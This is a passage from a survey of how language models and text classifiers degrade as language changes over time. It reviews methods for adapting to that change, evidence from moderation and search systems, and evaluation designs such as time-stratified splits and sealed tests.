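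$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

The result, $\tau_t$, is a time vector. Adding it back to the original weights gives a model specialised in that period. Vectors from nearby years point in similar directions. The more two vectors differ, the worse a model from one year does on text from the other.

This suggests that averaging the vectors of two periods could produce a model for the time between them. In a test of predicting political affiliation from tweets written from 2016 to 2019, the model fine-tuned on 2015 had an average F1 score of 0.69 and the 2020 model 0.70. Averaging their vectors raised the score to 0.78, close to the 0.83 of models fine-tuned on the same years as the test tweets. For predicting news text, averaging lowered perplexity only from 13.84 to 13.77, compared with 13.65 for a model fine-tuned on the test year.

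Averaging could be useful for an archive with missing years, but it doesn't prepare a model for an unknown future. It is interpolation, because it uses tweets from 2020, which is after the test years.

The paper's method for future years also depends on later text. Suppose a developer has labelled tweets from year $j$ but only unlabelled tweets from a later year $k$. The researchers estimate the vector for the labelled task in year $k$ as

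$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1 \tau_j + \left(\alpha_2\, \tau_k^{\text{LM}} - \alpha_3\, \tau_j^{\text{LM}}\right),$$

where the vectors marked LM come from training on unlabelled text. The part in brackets represents how the language changed between the two years, and adding it moves the old classifier in that direction. This can save the cost of new labels, but the new language is already in the data. It is retrospective adaptation.

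The reported gains are also too favourable. The researchers tried 9 values of $\alpha_1$ and 6 each of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, or 324 combinations, and reported the best result on each target year. A developer without labels from that year could not have identified the best combination. Changing only $\alpha_1$, which uses no later text, also improved scores on many tasks, so some of the gain does not come from the direction of change.

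Averaging the vectors from all years did not produce a model that works well across all of them. On news text, the smallest T5 had a perplexity of 34.70 with averaged vectors and 29.17 when trained on all the years together.

Nylund and colleagues found a yearly pattern that could in principle help prepare a model for future text. They trained 58 models, each on one month of news, and tested every model on every month. Models did slightly better on the same calendar month in other years, but this gain was only about a seventh of the gain from training on the test month itself. The pattern probably reflects recurring news about holidays, elections and sports seasons more than any seasonal change in English.

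### Extrapolating beyond the last period

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested extrapolation without any later text. They updated models one period at a time, saved the weights after each update, and used only those saved weights to guess better ones for the future. If $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the last two sets of weights, the simplest guess continues in the same direction:

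$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a weight that rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in the last period would rise to 0.62 in the next. The researchers also tried averaging past weights and shrinking the latest ones towards zero.

The tests covered news text, news summaries, headline categories, the subjects of academic papers and two image tasks, with models of 70 to 770 million parameters. On news summaries, a model trained once in January 2012 later had a perplexity about 30% higher than one updated every month, so there was a lot of room for improvement. But no method consistently beat using the latest weights, and many did worse. The best value of $\alpha$ was sometimes negative, which means moving back towards the older weights would have worked better than continuing forward.

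One difficulty is that different weights can produce the same model. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $h(2x) - h(-x)$, and swapping the units changes the order of the weights but not the output. If two training runs end with opposite orders, averaging their weights gives each unit an output weight of zero, the average of 1 and −1, so the averaged network always returns zero. Starting each update from the previous weights should make such swaps less likely, but the weights may still follow a curved path, which linear extrapolation cannot predict.

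Shrinking the latest weights was the only method that consistently avoided making performance worse. In a simple classifier, multiplying all the weights by 0.9 lowers a 95% prediction to about 93% without changing the chosen label. Slightly lower confidence is sensible when the future is uncertain, but shrinking the weights doesn't require any idea of what will change.

These results are strong evidence against forecasting a language model's weights from a few earlier versions. They are weaker evidence about methods that can also use the dated training examples, because the methods tested could use only the saved weights.

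An older proposal extrapolates the data instead of the model. In *Predicting and Monitoring Changes in Scoring Data*, Hofer and Krempl (2015) place fixed points across the range of a variable and weight each point by how common nearby values are. They track how the weights change over time, extend the trends, and add up the results to forecast the next distribution. A classifier can then use the forecast before the new data arrives.

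For "sick", the points could be its two senses, illness and praise. If praise made up 5%, 15% and 25% of uses in the last three years, the forecast for next year would be 35%. This method can't forecast a new sense before it appears, because there is no trend to extend.

Hofer and Krempl tested the method on 45,211 bank marketing records covering 30 months, not on text. Extrapolation improved the forecast for some variables and made it worse for others, so they recommend comparing each forecast with new unlabelled data and keeping whichever version fits best. This check requires some data from the period being forecast. It would also be harder to apply to text, since each of the many thousands of words in a vocabulary could follow its own trend.

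### Weighting examples by how fast they date

Training on only the latest data treats all old examples as equally out of date. But a review that calls a phone slow is probably still useful ten years later, while one full of slang may not be. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, train a helper network to estimate how quickly each example loses its value. An example $x$ of age $s$ gets the weight

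$$w(x, s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\, e^{-a_k s}.$$

The $a_k$ are fixed decay rates, ranging from very slow to very fast, and the helper's outputs $g_k(x)$ determine how much each rate counts for this example. A six-year-old example keeps 12.5% of its weight if the half-life is two years, and 81% if it is twenty years.

The helper learns these rates from data from the few months just after the training period. The main model trains on the weighted examples, and an algorithm then adjusts the helper to lower the main model's error on those later months. This method makes each pass through the training data take 20 to 50% longer.

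The largest test used about 39 million photos spanning roughly ten years. The models had to identify which of 712 places each photo came from. They trained on photos from the first half of the period and were not updated during the second.

| Training method | Accuracy in first test year | Accuracy in fifth test year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.9% | 41.0% |
| Best rival method | 47.2% | 43.3% |
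| Learned decay weights | 49.1% | 47.2% |

By the fifth year, the learned weights gave a relative gain of 15%, or 6.2 percentage points. About half of that gain was present in the first year, and the rest came from slower decay. A single decay rate for all photos also beat equal weights, but by less, so part of the gain came from letting the rate vary by photo.

The frozen model even did better for about three and a half years than versions that kept learning from new photos. Those versions started about six points lower because they could not return to older data, so the comparison is better evidence of their forgetting than of the frozen model's ability to anticipate change. In a later account of the work for Google, *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* (2024), Jain and Shenoy add that their method gives up accuracy on the distant past by design, which would be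 a drawback for a system that also has to understand older usage.

In another image collection, the helper favoured photos of modern-looking cameras and computers. These are a reasonable guess at what the near future will look like, but photos of newer cameras are weak evidence about new word senses.

### Text results and stable features

Jain and Shenoy also report results on two text tasks from *Wild-Time*, a benchmark by Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022). In one, a model trained on HuffPost headlines up to 2015 sorts later headlines into 11 news categories. In the other, the arXiv task that Thomas and colleagues later used, a model predicts a paper's subject from its title.

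Yao and colleagues tested whether methods for learning stable features hold up better over time. They divided the training years into overlapping windows and tried several such methods. CORAL makes the model's internal features statistically similar across windows. IRM trains the model to use features on which the same classifier works best in every window, and GroupDRO focuses training on the window with the highest error. LISA mixes pairs of examples so that the model relies less on details tied to one setting.

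The table gives accuracy on text written after the training period. All rows except the decay weights come from Yao and colleagues, who used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT.

| Method | Headlines | arXiv titles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all past years | 70.4% | 45.9% |
| Fine-tuning on each period in order | 69.6% | 50.3% |
| CORAL | 70.1% | 42.3% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | 69.5% | 39.1% |
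| LISA | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| Learned decay weights | 73.1% | 49.6% |

None of the stable-feature methods in the table beat ordinary training on headlines. On arXiv titles, only LISA did better than ordinary training, and fine-tuning in date order did better than LISA. That simple method favours the latest period because the model trains on it last.

An example from the arXiv data suggests why stability can be the wrong goal. Papers on attacks against neural networks used to belong mostly to computer security and later became more common in machine learning. A method that relies only on phrases with the same meaning in every window has to ignore phrases about these attacks, even though the latest papers show which field they now belong to. Stable features should help more when the old association holds and only passing topics change.

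Jain and Shenoy's learned decay weights did best on headlines but slightly worse than fine-tuning on arXiv titles. Their table leaves out the fine-tuning results, so the method appears to be the best on both tasks. Much of its gain is also unrelated to time. On headlines, it beat ordinary training by 2.7 points on later text and 2.2 points on text from the training period. On arXiv titles, the gains were 3.6 and 2.1 points. The method therefore reduced decay by about 0.5 points on headlines and 1.5 on titles.

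The choice of validation data may explain part of even that reduction. Yao and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a random sample from all the training years, whereas Jain and Shenoy normally validate on the most recent data. Giving every method the same recent validation data would show how much the weights contribute.

With ordinary training, performance on headlines fell from 79.4% in the training period to 70.4% on later text. This drop is also not typical of text in general, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets that showed a large and gradual drop.

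### Learning the pattern of past shifts

Temporal domain generalisation treats each period as a separate domain and uses the pattern of past shifts to try to improve a model's performance in the next period. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) gives changes in vocabulary and in the meaning of memes as reasons to apply it to text. There has been little work of this kind on text, and *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) notes that very few studies have treated time periods as domains and developed new methods to model the shifts between them.

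*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports the most promising recent result, from a method called LoTiC. One test used an artificial task in which two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate from one period to the next. The table shows error rates on future periods.

| Method | DistilBERT | Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
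| Training on all past periods | 18.5% | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| Training on the last period | 12.7% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Averaging temporal experts | 21.8% | 25.6% | 17.3% |
| LoTiC | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The near-zero error is clear evidence that the model anticipated the rotation, because a model that had learned only the points' last positions would be wrong about many of them after they moved. Llama 3's larger size did not help, since it had the same error as DistilBERT when trained on the last period. But the rotation is perfectly regular, unlike changes in word meaning.

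LoTiC ranked first in nine of ten settings on four benchmarks with natural change, including text classification with DistilBERT and Qwen3. The methods it was compared with included training on the last period, so this is the best current evidence that a prospective method can beat training on recent data on real text. However, the ranking combines text and image tasks and does not show how large LoTiC's lead was. A higher score on later text also does not show whether the model predicted any change in meaning.

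The result seems to conflict with Madaan and colleagues' finding that nothing reliably beats the latest weights. The difference may arise because their methods used only saved weights, while temporal domain generalisation usually learns from the earlier examples themselves. To settle the question, researchers would have to run both kinds of method on the same text, choose all settings before the test period and separately score words whose meanings have changed.

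### Predicting how long a classifier will last

A developer who cannot slow a model's decay may still be able to forecast it. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) asked whether a short period of labelled data is enough to predict how well a text classifier will perform on later data. They used a stance dataset (whether a text supports or opposes something) from 2014 to 2019, a sentiment dataset from 2013 to 2020, and a set of book reviews from 2000 to 2018. They kept the balance of labels the same in every year, so label shift could not explain a drop in performance.

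For each classifier, they filled an evaluation matrix and averaged the cells with the same gap between training and test year. A gap is positive when the test year is later. Averages for larger gaps are less reliable because they come from fewer pairs of years. Six years of data provide five pairs with a gap of +1 but only one with a gap of +5, so an unusually hard test year could look like rapid decay.

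Performance fell over time on all three datasets, but less for book reviews than for social media, where subjects and vocabulary change faster. The classifier that did best on text from its own period usually remained the best on later text, because the competing models' performance fell by similar amounts. An ordinary test on current data may therefore be enough to choose between models. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues found that the pretrained model that scored higher for the latest year was nearly always the better one for the following year.

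Predicting the size of the drop is harder. Alkhalifa and colleagues found two signs that help: the trend in performance over a short labelled period, and how familiar one year's text looks compared with another's. The second requires no labels, so a developer could calculate it each year on incoming text. As an example of the first, if a classifier falls from 80% to 78% in its first year, a straight-line projection puts it at 70% after five years. Thomas and colleagues' forecasts suggest treating such projections with caution, because scores rarely follow a straight line for long.

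Such a forecast can guide spending on new labels, though it doesn't keep the classifier accurate for longer. A developer with one classifier for book reviews and another for political posts could relabel the posts every year and check the reviews only occasionally.

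## Evidence from moderation and search

Comment filters and search engines must handle whatever people write each day. An operator's own log of errors by date would be the best record of how well they do, but few operators publish one. Researchers instead collect dated comments or queries from a working site and run systems on them afterwards. The text is real, but the people who wrote it were not reacting to the systems being tested.

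### A German newspaper before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues used 256,173 comments that readers sent to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators checked every comment before publication, and the data include the 16,850 they rejected, which scraping the website would have missed.

The researchers trained two classifiers on equal amounts of text and tested both on comments from November 2019 onwards. The older classifier learned only from comments posted before then. The control learned from comments across all 20 months, about a third of them from the test period. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

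| Test month | Control | Older classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 3.8 |
| January 2020 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 1.0 |
| February 2020 | 63.6 | 59.3 | 4.3 |
| March 2020 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 11.7 |
| June 2020 | 57.2 | 47.3 | 9.9 |

The gap stayed at about five points or less until February and then jumped, which looks like abrupt drift rather than steady ageing. "Corona" appeared more than 3,000 times in the comments from March and April but was not in the older classifier's training data.

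The older classifier lost 18.2 points between November and June, while the control, which had learned from pandemic comments, lost 12.1, about two thirds as much. The researchers suspect that the control still had too much old training data. The mix of accepted and rejected comments may also have varied from month to month, because the researchers balanced it only across the whole dataset.

In another test, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month periods and trained a classifier on each. The classifiers' scores fell by up to 31 points on later periods but hardly at all on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news has a "memory", since later coverage keeps much of the older vocabulary and adds to it.

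The paper recommends regular retraining but does not test it. The closest substitute is the control, which scored 4.2 points higher overall. Retraining would not achieve quite the same gain, because the control was trained on comments posted after many of those it was tested on.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers relied on the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs and could not use new words. Models that process whole sentences also degrade, however. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study by Florio and colleagues in which a BERT model lost 22.7 points on tweets within six months, compared with 28.4 for a simpler classifier. The newspaper's new words were mostly pandemic terms, names and usernames, so the newspaper results are better evidence about new subjects than about new meanings.

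### How a word becomes a slur, or stops being one

Moderation also has to handle sentences whose correct label changes over time. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult, so "What a gammon", once a remark about food, can now be abuse.

Words usually become slurs through use. If people keep showing contempt when they use a name for a group, listeners come to expect it, and speakers who mean no harm switch to another word. Most of the remaining uses are then hostile, which strengthens the association. Events can speed this up, as when some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic, although they still referred to the same people.

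Reclaiming works in the opposite direction. Members of the targeted group start using the slur for themselves with pride or affection. Suppose a short sentence containing the slur appears 25 times a month on a site, 20 times as an attack and 5 times among members of the group. A moderator who sees only the text should reject it, because 80% of its uses are hostile. If the group's own use then rises to 60 times a month while the attacks stay at 20, the hostile share falls to 25% and the most likely label changes to acceptable, even though the 20 attacks are as hateful as before. No single label is right for every use of the sentence, so a classifier would need to know who is speaking to whom.

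Old test sets can also count up-to-date answers as mistakes. If annotators labelled "what a gammon" as harmless before the insult spread, a model that flags it as abusive is marked wrong.

### Twenty models on dated posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 20 models to label texts as respectful or toxic, without giving them any examples. The models, all now old, range from small research models to OpenAI's GPT-4o and include two moderation services, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective.

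The first experiment used English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022. The researchers computed F1 for each year and averaged the scores. They did not try to separate new meanings from new topics or changed attitudes.

| Model | Hateful posts, 2017 | Hateful posts, 2022 | Other posts, 2017 | Other posts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 60.3 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
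| FLAN-T5-xl | 74.8 | 55.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Perspective | 49.4 | 44.3 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| mT0-large | 50.5 | 38.1 | 54.6 | 62.9 |

Most models got worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying non-hateful ones. The researchers think the models rely too much on older word associations, such as the link between "gammon" and ham.

A change in the mix of posts explains much of this pattern. One model, FLAN-T5-small, did not correctly identify a single hateful post in any year, apparently because it called everything respectful. If a share $q$ of posts is not hateful, such a model has an F1 score on those posts of

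$$\frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

Its scores of 67.1 in 2017 and 82.8 in 2022 imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. F1 for a category tends to fall when the category becomes rarer, even if the model behaves as before.

GPT-4o's scores for 2017 fit a model that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others. With the same behaviour and the 2022 mix, its F1 on hateful posts would be

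$$\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.29}{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.29 + 0.2 \times 0.29 + 0.3 \times 0.71} \approx 63\%.$$

The changed mix therefore accounts for about 13 of the 16 points that GPT-4o lost, and for a little over half of the loss for FLAN-T5-xl and Perspective. Changes in language or harder posts may explain some of the rest.

The second experiment used 341 sentence pairs from NEO-BENCH, in which the correct label should be the same with or without the neologism. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so for 9.4%. Perspective changed its label for only 2.9% and had the highest F1 score, at 70.7. Three models never changed a label, but only because they gave every sentence the same one.

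The experiment did not include a comparison in which one ordinary word replaces another. Some models may change their answer after any small edit, so the rates are an upper limit on the effect of novelty. Most of the words, such as "doomscrolling", are also unrelated to hate.

### Whether undated tests pick the wrong model

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' ranking in each experiment with their ranking on four established hate speech benchmarks that have no dates. They report rank correlations from −0.31 to 0.19, where 0 means no relation, and conclude that static benchmarks do not reliably indicate how well models perform as language changes.

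These values do not match the scores printed in the same paper. The table compares the reported correlations with those calculated from the printed scores, using the average across years for the dated posts and F1 for the sentences with new words.

| Static benchmark | Dated posts, reported | Dated posts, recalculated | New words, reported | New words, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 0.66 |
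| Dynabench | −0.15 | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The published correlations therefore seem to contain an error. Even if they were correct, they would be weak evidence, because all eight of their 90% confidence intervals include zero. In the scores, models that do well on static benchmarks mostly do well on the dated posts too. Some of this agreement is expected, because the list includes small models that do badly on everything.

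The rankings do differ on which model is best, which matters most to a developer choosing one. Three versions of RoBERTa trained on Dynabench examples ranked 1st to 3rd on HateCheck but 9th to 11th on the dated posts, where the HateCheck winner scored 59.2. GPT-4o ranked 1st on the dated posts with 70.8, but between 5th and 11th on the static benchmarks.

This disagreement may not be due to time, because the Singapore posts also differ from the benchmarks in source, subjects and labelling. Within the dated posts, GPT-4o scored highest on hateful posts in every year from 2017 to 2022, so the best model for one year was also the best for the next. Alkhalifa and colleagues found much the same with their classifiers.

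### Search engines tested month by month

LongEval, part of the evaluation conference CLEF, has tested search systems over time since 2023. It takes documents and queries from a working search engine and divides them into dated snapshots. Participants build a system with data from the training period, then run the same system on each later snapshot. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) points out that the documents, users' needs and the results users consider relevant all change between snapshots.

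Each system gets a score, nDCG, that is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the list. One of the campaign's measures, according to LongEval, is the relative drop in this score. If a system scores $s_1$ on the first snapshot and $s_t$ on a later one, its relative loss is

$$\frac{s_1 - s_t}{s_1}.$$

A large loss may only mean that the later snapshot is harder. The organisers therefore also compare each system with BM25, a standard keyword search. If $b_t$ is the BM25 score on snapshot $t$, the system's relative advantage is

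$$A_t = \frac{s_t - b_t}{b_t},$$

and the measure is $A_1 - A_t$. A negative value means that the advantage grew.

The 2025 web task used queries and pages from the French search engine Qwant. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 2023 from systems trained on data up to February 2023. The scores below are out of 100 and count only the first ten search results.

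| System | March | May | August | Loss, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (adds page titles and matches web addresses) | 48.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 | 22% |
| Baseline that promotes pages users clicked earlier | 52.9 | 49.8 | 37.4 | 29% |
| RACOON (rewrites queries and uses earlier relevance data) | 54.6 | 45.2 | 36.8 | 33% |
| BM25 keyword search | 28.2 | 29.3 | 25.4 | 10% |

Earlier clicks were most useful in March, just after the training period, and the two systems that used them declined the most by August. Both still did far better than BM25, which declined the least. A system's stability is a poor guide to its quality, and the organisers note that the most effective systems are often not the steadiest. The ranking of all the systems barely changed between March and August, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

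The choice of starting point affects the apparent rate of decline. Average scores rose over time in the 2023 campaign, fell in 2024, and fell only slightly in 2025, even though the 2024 and 2025 campaigns had some months in common. In the 2025 task on scientific papers, one keyword system scored 10.2 on queries from late 2024 and 29.2 on queries from January 2025. The system was fixed, so the two sets of queries must differ in difficulty.

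### Results from 2026

The 2026 programme listed by CLEF has no web search task, but the task on scientific papers continued with three snapshots from 2025. The following results, which include two official baselines, come from one team's paper, *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Wu and Yang, 2026).

| System | March–May | June–August | September–November | Total loss |
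|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on titles and abstracts (baseline) | 27.0 | 23.6 | 14.0 | 48% |
| Qwen3 vector search (baseline) | 22.8 | 18.9 | 12.5 | 45% |
| BM25 on full text | 27.5 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 44% |
| BM25 on full text, adjusted for dates | 28.5 | 26.7 | 18.0 | 37% |

BM25 ranks documents by how often the query's words occur in them and how rare those words are in the collection, so it has no training text that could go out of date. Its score still fell by almost half, so the loss must come from the later queries, documents and clicks. Qwen3, which depends on training text, lost slightly less. These results are therefore no evidence that what Qwen3 learned about language became outdated over the six months.

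The date adjustment gives more weight to newer papers for queries about current topics and to older papers for queries about established work. Its advantage over the same system without dates grew from 1.0 to 2.7 points. The team developed it using relevance data from the first snapshot only, so the gain is prospective, but it comes from using the age of papers rather than from handling new words.

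The gain may not be easy to repeat. In Wu and Yang's own trials on the first snapshot, a version of the adjustment cut full-text search's score from 33.0 to 0.9, apparently because its weights were badly set. Wu and Yang did not test whether the official differences were statistically significant.

Some collections change less. *Still Fresh?* (2026) checked 203 questions about the programming framework LangChain against a newer version of the technical documentation. All but one still had supporting documents, partly because some functions had moved to competing frameworks that the collection also covers. The ranking of search systems also stayed much the same.

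### When people and models react to each other

People may reword comments that a filter blocks, but none of these studies can measure this. Human moderators made the decisions at the German newspaper, so any rewording was a response to them. The models in *Hatevolution* labelled existing posts. LongEval's clicks depend on the search engine that supplied the data, not on the participants' systems, so a relevant page that this engine never showed could not receive a click.

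The closest evidence comes from the RoBERTa models in Di Bonaventura and colleagues' study, which were trained on Dynabench data. In each Dynabench round, people write texts meant to fool the current model, and developers train the next version on them. Over four rounds, the models' scores on HateCheck rose from 62.4 to 94.9, but their scores on the dated posts were 59.8, 55.3, 56.4 and 59.2, so the additional rounds did not help there. Training against deliberate attempts to fool a model is therefore not a reliable way to prepare it for ordinary change. The posts do not show whether it prepares a model for users trying to get past a live filter.

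A live filter can also corrupt its own training data. If a reworded harmful comment gets through and nobody checks it, the log records it as acceptable, and a classifier retrained on that log learns to treat the new wording as harmless. Operators can reduce this problem by having people check a random sample of accepted comments.

Language models also affect the text that later models learn from. Thomas and colleagues found that phrases like "rich tapestry" became more common in their web crawls after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. This increase does not show how many of the phrases came from models and how many from people who had adopted them, or how the phrases affected later models.

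How far this process could go is conjecture, but a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose people use a phrase at a constant rate $h$, models write a share $r$ of each new crawl, and each model uses the phrase $k$ times as often as the crawl it learned from. If $f_n$ is the phrase's frequency in crawl $n$, then

$$f_{n+1} = (1-r)\,h + r\,k\,f_n.$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $k = 3$, the frequency settles at twice the human rate. With $k = 6$, $rk$ exceeds 1, and the frequency keeps growing until something stops it, such as developers filtering out the phrase. These values of $r$ and $k$ are invented. The calculation also leaves out older training text, which would slow the growth, and people copying the models, which would speed it up.

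Both processes make usage harder to forecast. If a platform predicts that an insult will spread and blocks it, users may drop the word, and the forecast will be wrong because the platform acted on it. This is a practical example of the formal case in which a learner's predictions alter future data. To be useful, a forecast would therefore have to include an explicit assumption about moderation policy.

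Chatbots also make forecasts based on web text less reliable. Text from before November 2022 contains little evidence of how chatbots affect word frequencies when many people use them. In later text, a phrase may become more common because a few popular models use it often, and the trend could reverse as soon as their developers release new versions.

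## Which evaluation designs reward both kinds of robustness

Developers have to choose a comment filter or search engine before the text it will handle exists, so they rely on tests. These tests cover different periods, and only some let the system learn between periods. The same system can therefore rank first in one test and last in another.

### Random and time-stratified splits

In a random split, the test examples come from the same years as the training examples. This design takes the least work, and it rewards a good fit to a known period. A system can pass by learning details that soon stop being useful, such as the name of a politician whom commenters insulted for one month, because comments from that month appear in both the training and test sets.

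*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new samples across a range of language tasks. Standard splits, which often follow publication date, overestimated it slightly less. Justen and colleagues compared comment classifiers to measure this overestimation, and their control's 4.2-point advantage is an estimate of it.

Such a gap can be attributed to time only if both splits have the same amount of training data. *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026) matched them at 21,654 training and 17,279 test examples. Scores on the random split were about 1 to 6.5 times those on the time-stratified split, depending on the model. For one fine-tuned model, matching the sizes cut the ratio from 2.72 to 1.75. The ratios exaggerate the gap because every model was close to guessing on later news, with a best correlation of 0.060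 between predicted and true labels. One ratio was 28.9 because its denominator was 0.001.

Random splits do less harm when the data have no order in time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) used the same kind of size-matched control and found no gap on currency-market data. A random split can also put entries by the same person in both the training and test sets, as it does with the daily diaries in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026). Some conclusions in that paper reversed when the test used future days or unseen people instead.

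A time-stratified split trains a model on text from before a chosen date and tests it on later text, so it rewards performance on future language. Its main drawback is that the newest data cannot be used for training. Developers can still gain an unfair advantage by choosing a model's settings on text from the test years. Agarwal and Nenkova found that this can exaggerate the benefit of newer training data, so they recommend choosing settings only on text from the training years.

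They also recommend testing every combination of training and test period. If they had tested name-finding only on tweets from 2019, they would have concluded that continued pretraining worked well, but its effect was inconsistent across the other years.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, filled in such a grid for school portraits, product reviews and paper abstracts. They conclude that the model that scores best at training time is often the least robust later. When the models sorted the portraits by sex, convolutional networks started at about 92.8% accuracy and lost almost 14 points on later years. The steadiest model, a small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure, lost 7.1 points.

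But the steady network started at 69.3%, so it averaged about 62% on later years, against 79% for the convolutional networks. On reviews, too, the models that fitted best got worse fastest, and the ranking reversed only on the most distant years. Ranking models by smallest drop would therefore often put the worse model first. Stability also did not carry over between tasks. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, had the smallest drop of any model on reviews and one of the largest on abstracts.

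### Benchmarks that change and streams that never stop

A split by date gives little protection if the test items are already in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have only been pretrained, can reproduce complete questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. Giving no credit for those items substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking.

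Some benchmarks regularly replace their items to prevent this. For example, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on text collected in July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. The score is a compression rate, which is Kocur's bits per byte divided by eight and written as a percentage. A rate of 10% means that a program using the model's predictions could compress the text to a tenth of its original size.

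A model can do well here without coping especially well with new language. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, compressed the news of July 2026 to 8.01% of its original size, while the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5 9B reached only 8.60%. Differences in training data and general quality evidently mattered more than the models' ages. Tan and colleagues also found that models that compressed text better scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They caution that a recent publication date does not prove that a test set is free of text the model was trained on; a new page can repeat old text.

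A regularly refreshed benchmark rewards different things depending on its entry rules. If developers may submit new versions each round, it mostly rewards fast retraining. If the same models are tested over several rounds, as the search systems in LongEval are, it also measures how much their performance declines over time.

Refreshing a benchmark takes a lot of work. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in obscure languages, commits its maintainers to writing at least 40 new private problems every six months and rerunning every reported model. A test of natural language would also need people to label each new batch.

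IEEE's overview *Concept drift* describes test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation, in which each incoming example first tests the system and then trains it. This method needs no separate test set and rewards quick adaptation, but neighbouring examples often share a label, which a system can exploit.

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) shows how accurate a classifier can be without looking at its input. The classifier predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On a stream of landmark photos with 10,788 classes, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On a stream of 39 million photos sorted by location, it was right 17% of the time.

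They then trained a real network to overfit to recent examples. It was right on 82% of incoming landmark photos but only 5% of earlier ones. They propose testing on examples slightly further ahead, using the smallest gap at which recent labels stop helping, and scoring retention separately. Under this measure, methods that kept and reused older data did best. The experiments used photos, but a model could also exploit recent labels when classifying comments, since an angry thread can produce a long run of rejections.

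### Sealed models and futures that have already happened

In a sealed test, the developer saves a system before the test text exists and later runs it unchanged. This is the cleanest measure of forward performance because nobody can tune the system to text that has not been written yet. However, checking a claim about two years of robustness takes two years. A system can still pass because it is better overall or because the test topics stayed the same. If it can search the web, it can also use new information even though its weights are fixed, so testers should score it with and without search.

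A model's score can drop on questions written after its training cutoff because it memorised the older questions, even if the language has not changed. *Test of Time* (2025) describes studies that compare scores before and after the cutoff to detect leaked test questions. Rewording the older questions helps to separate memorisation from language change, since it should lower a score that depends on memorised text.

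Researchers can test time-bounded models on later text without waiting for it to be written. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the probability that TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while Llama 3.1 8B showed little difference between periods. A series of models with successive cutoffs, such as the 125 StoriesLM models that Kocur lists, could fill a whole evaluation matrix this way.

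The easiest way for a model to pass this test is through accidental leakage, because any later text in its training data makes the future less surprising. Luo and colleagues mention a model with a 1930 cutoff that correctly named the American president in 1936. Library stamps and scanning notes can add later text to old books. Training a model to follow instructions can also introduce modern language, so the team built the training replies from documents written before 1913, using only words in each document and a short list of function words.

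These precautions produce a weaker model. TypewriterLM, which learned from 54 billion tokens of old text, correctly answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions, compared with 77.4% for the smaller Qwen3 4B. The questions' modern wording and content may explain some of the gap. It is unclear whether a technique that helps such a model handle what came after its training data would help a much stronger one. The event test mixes new facts with new words, so it only partly measures linguistic change.

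*Chronologic* (2026) instead tests how well models represent the past. When researchers scored the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than chance, because they gave modern wording a higher probability than authentic wording. A model with a 1930 cutoff did best. But when models wrote out their answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.8 on filling gaps and the 1930 model scored only 1.5. A test of retention therefore needs to specify whether it measures the probabilities a model assigns or the answers it can write on request.

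### Invented words

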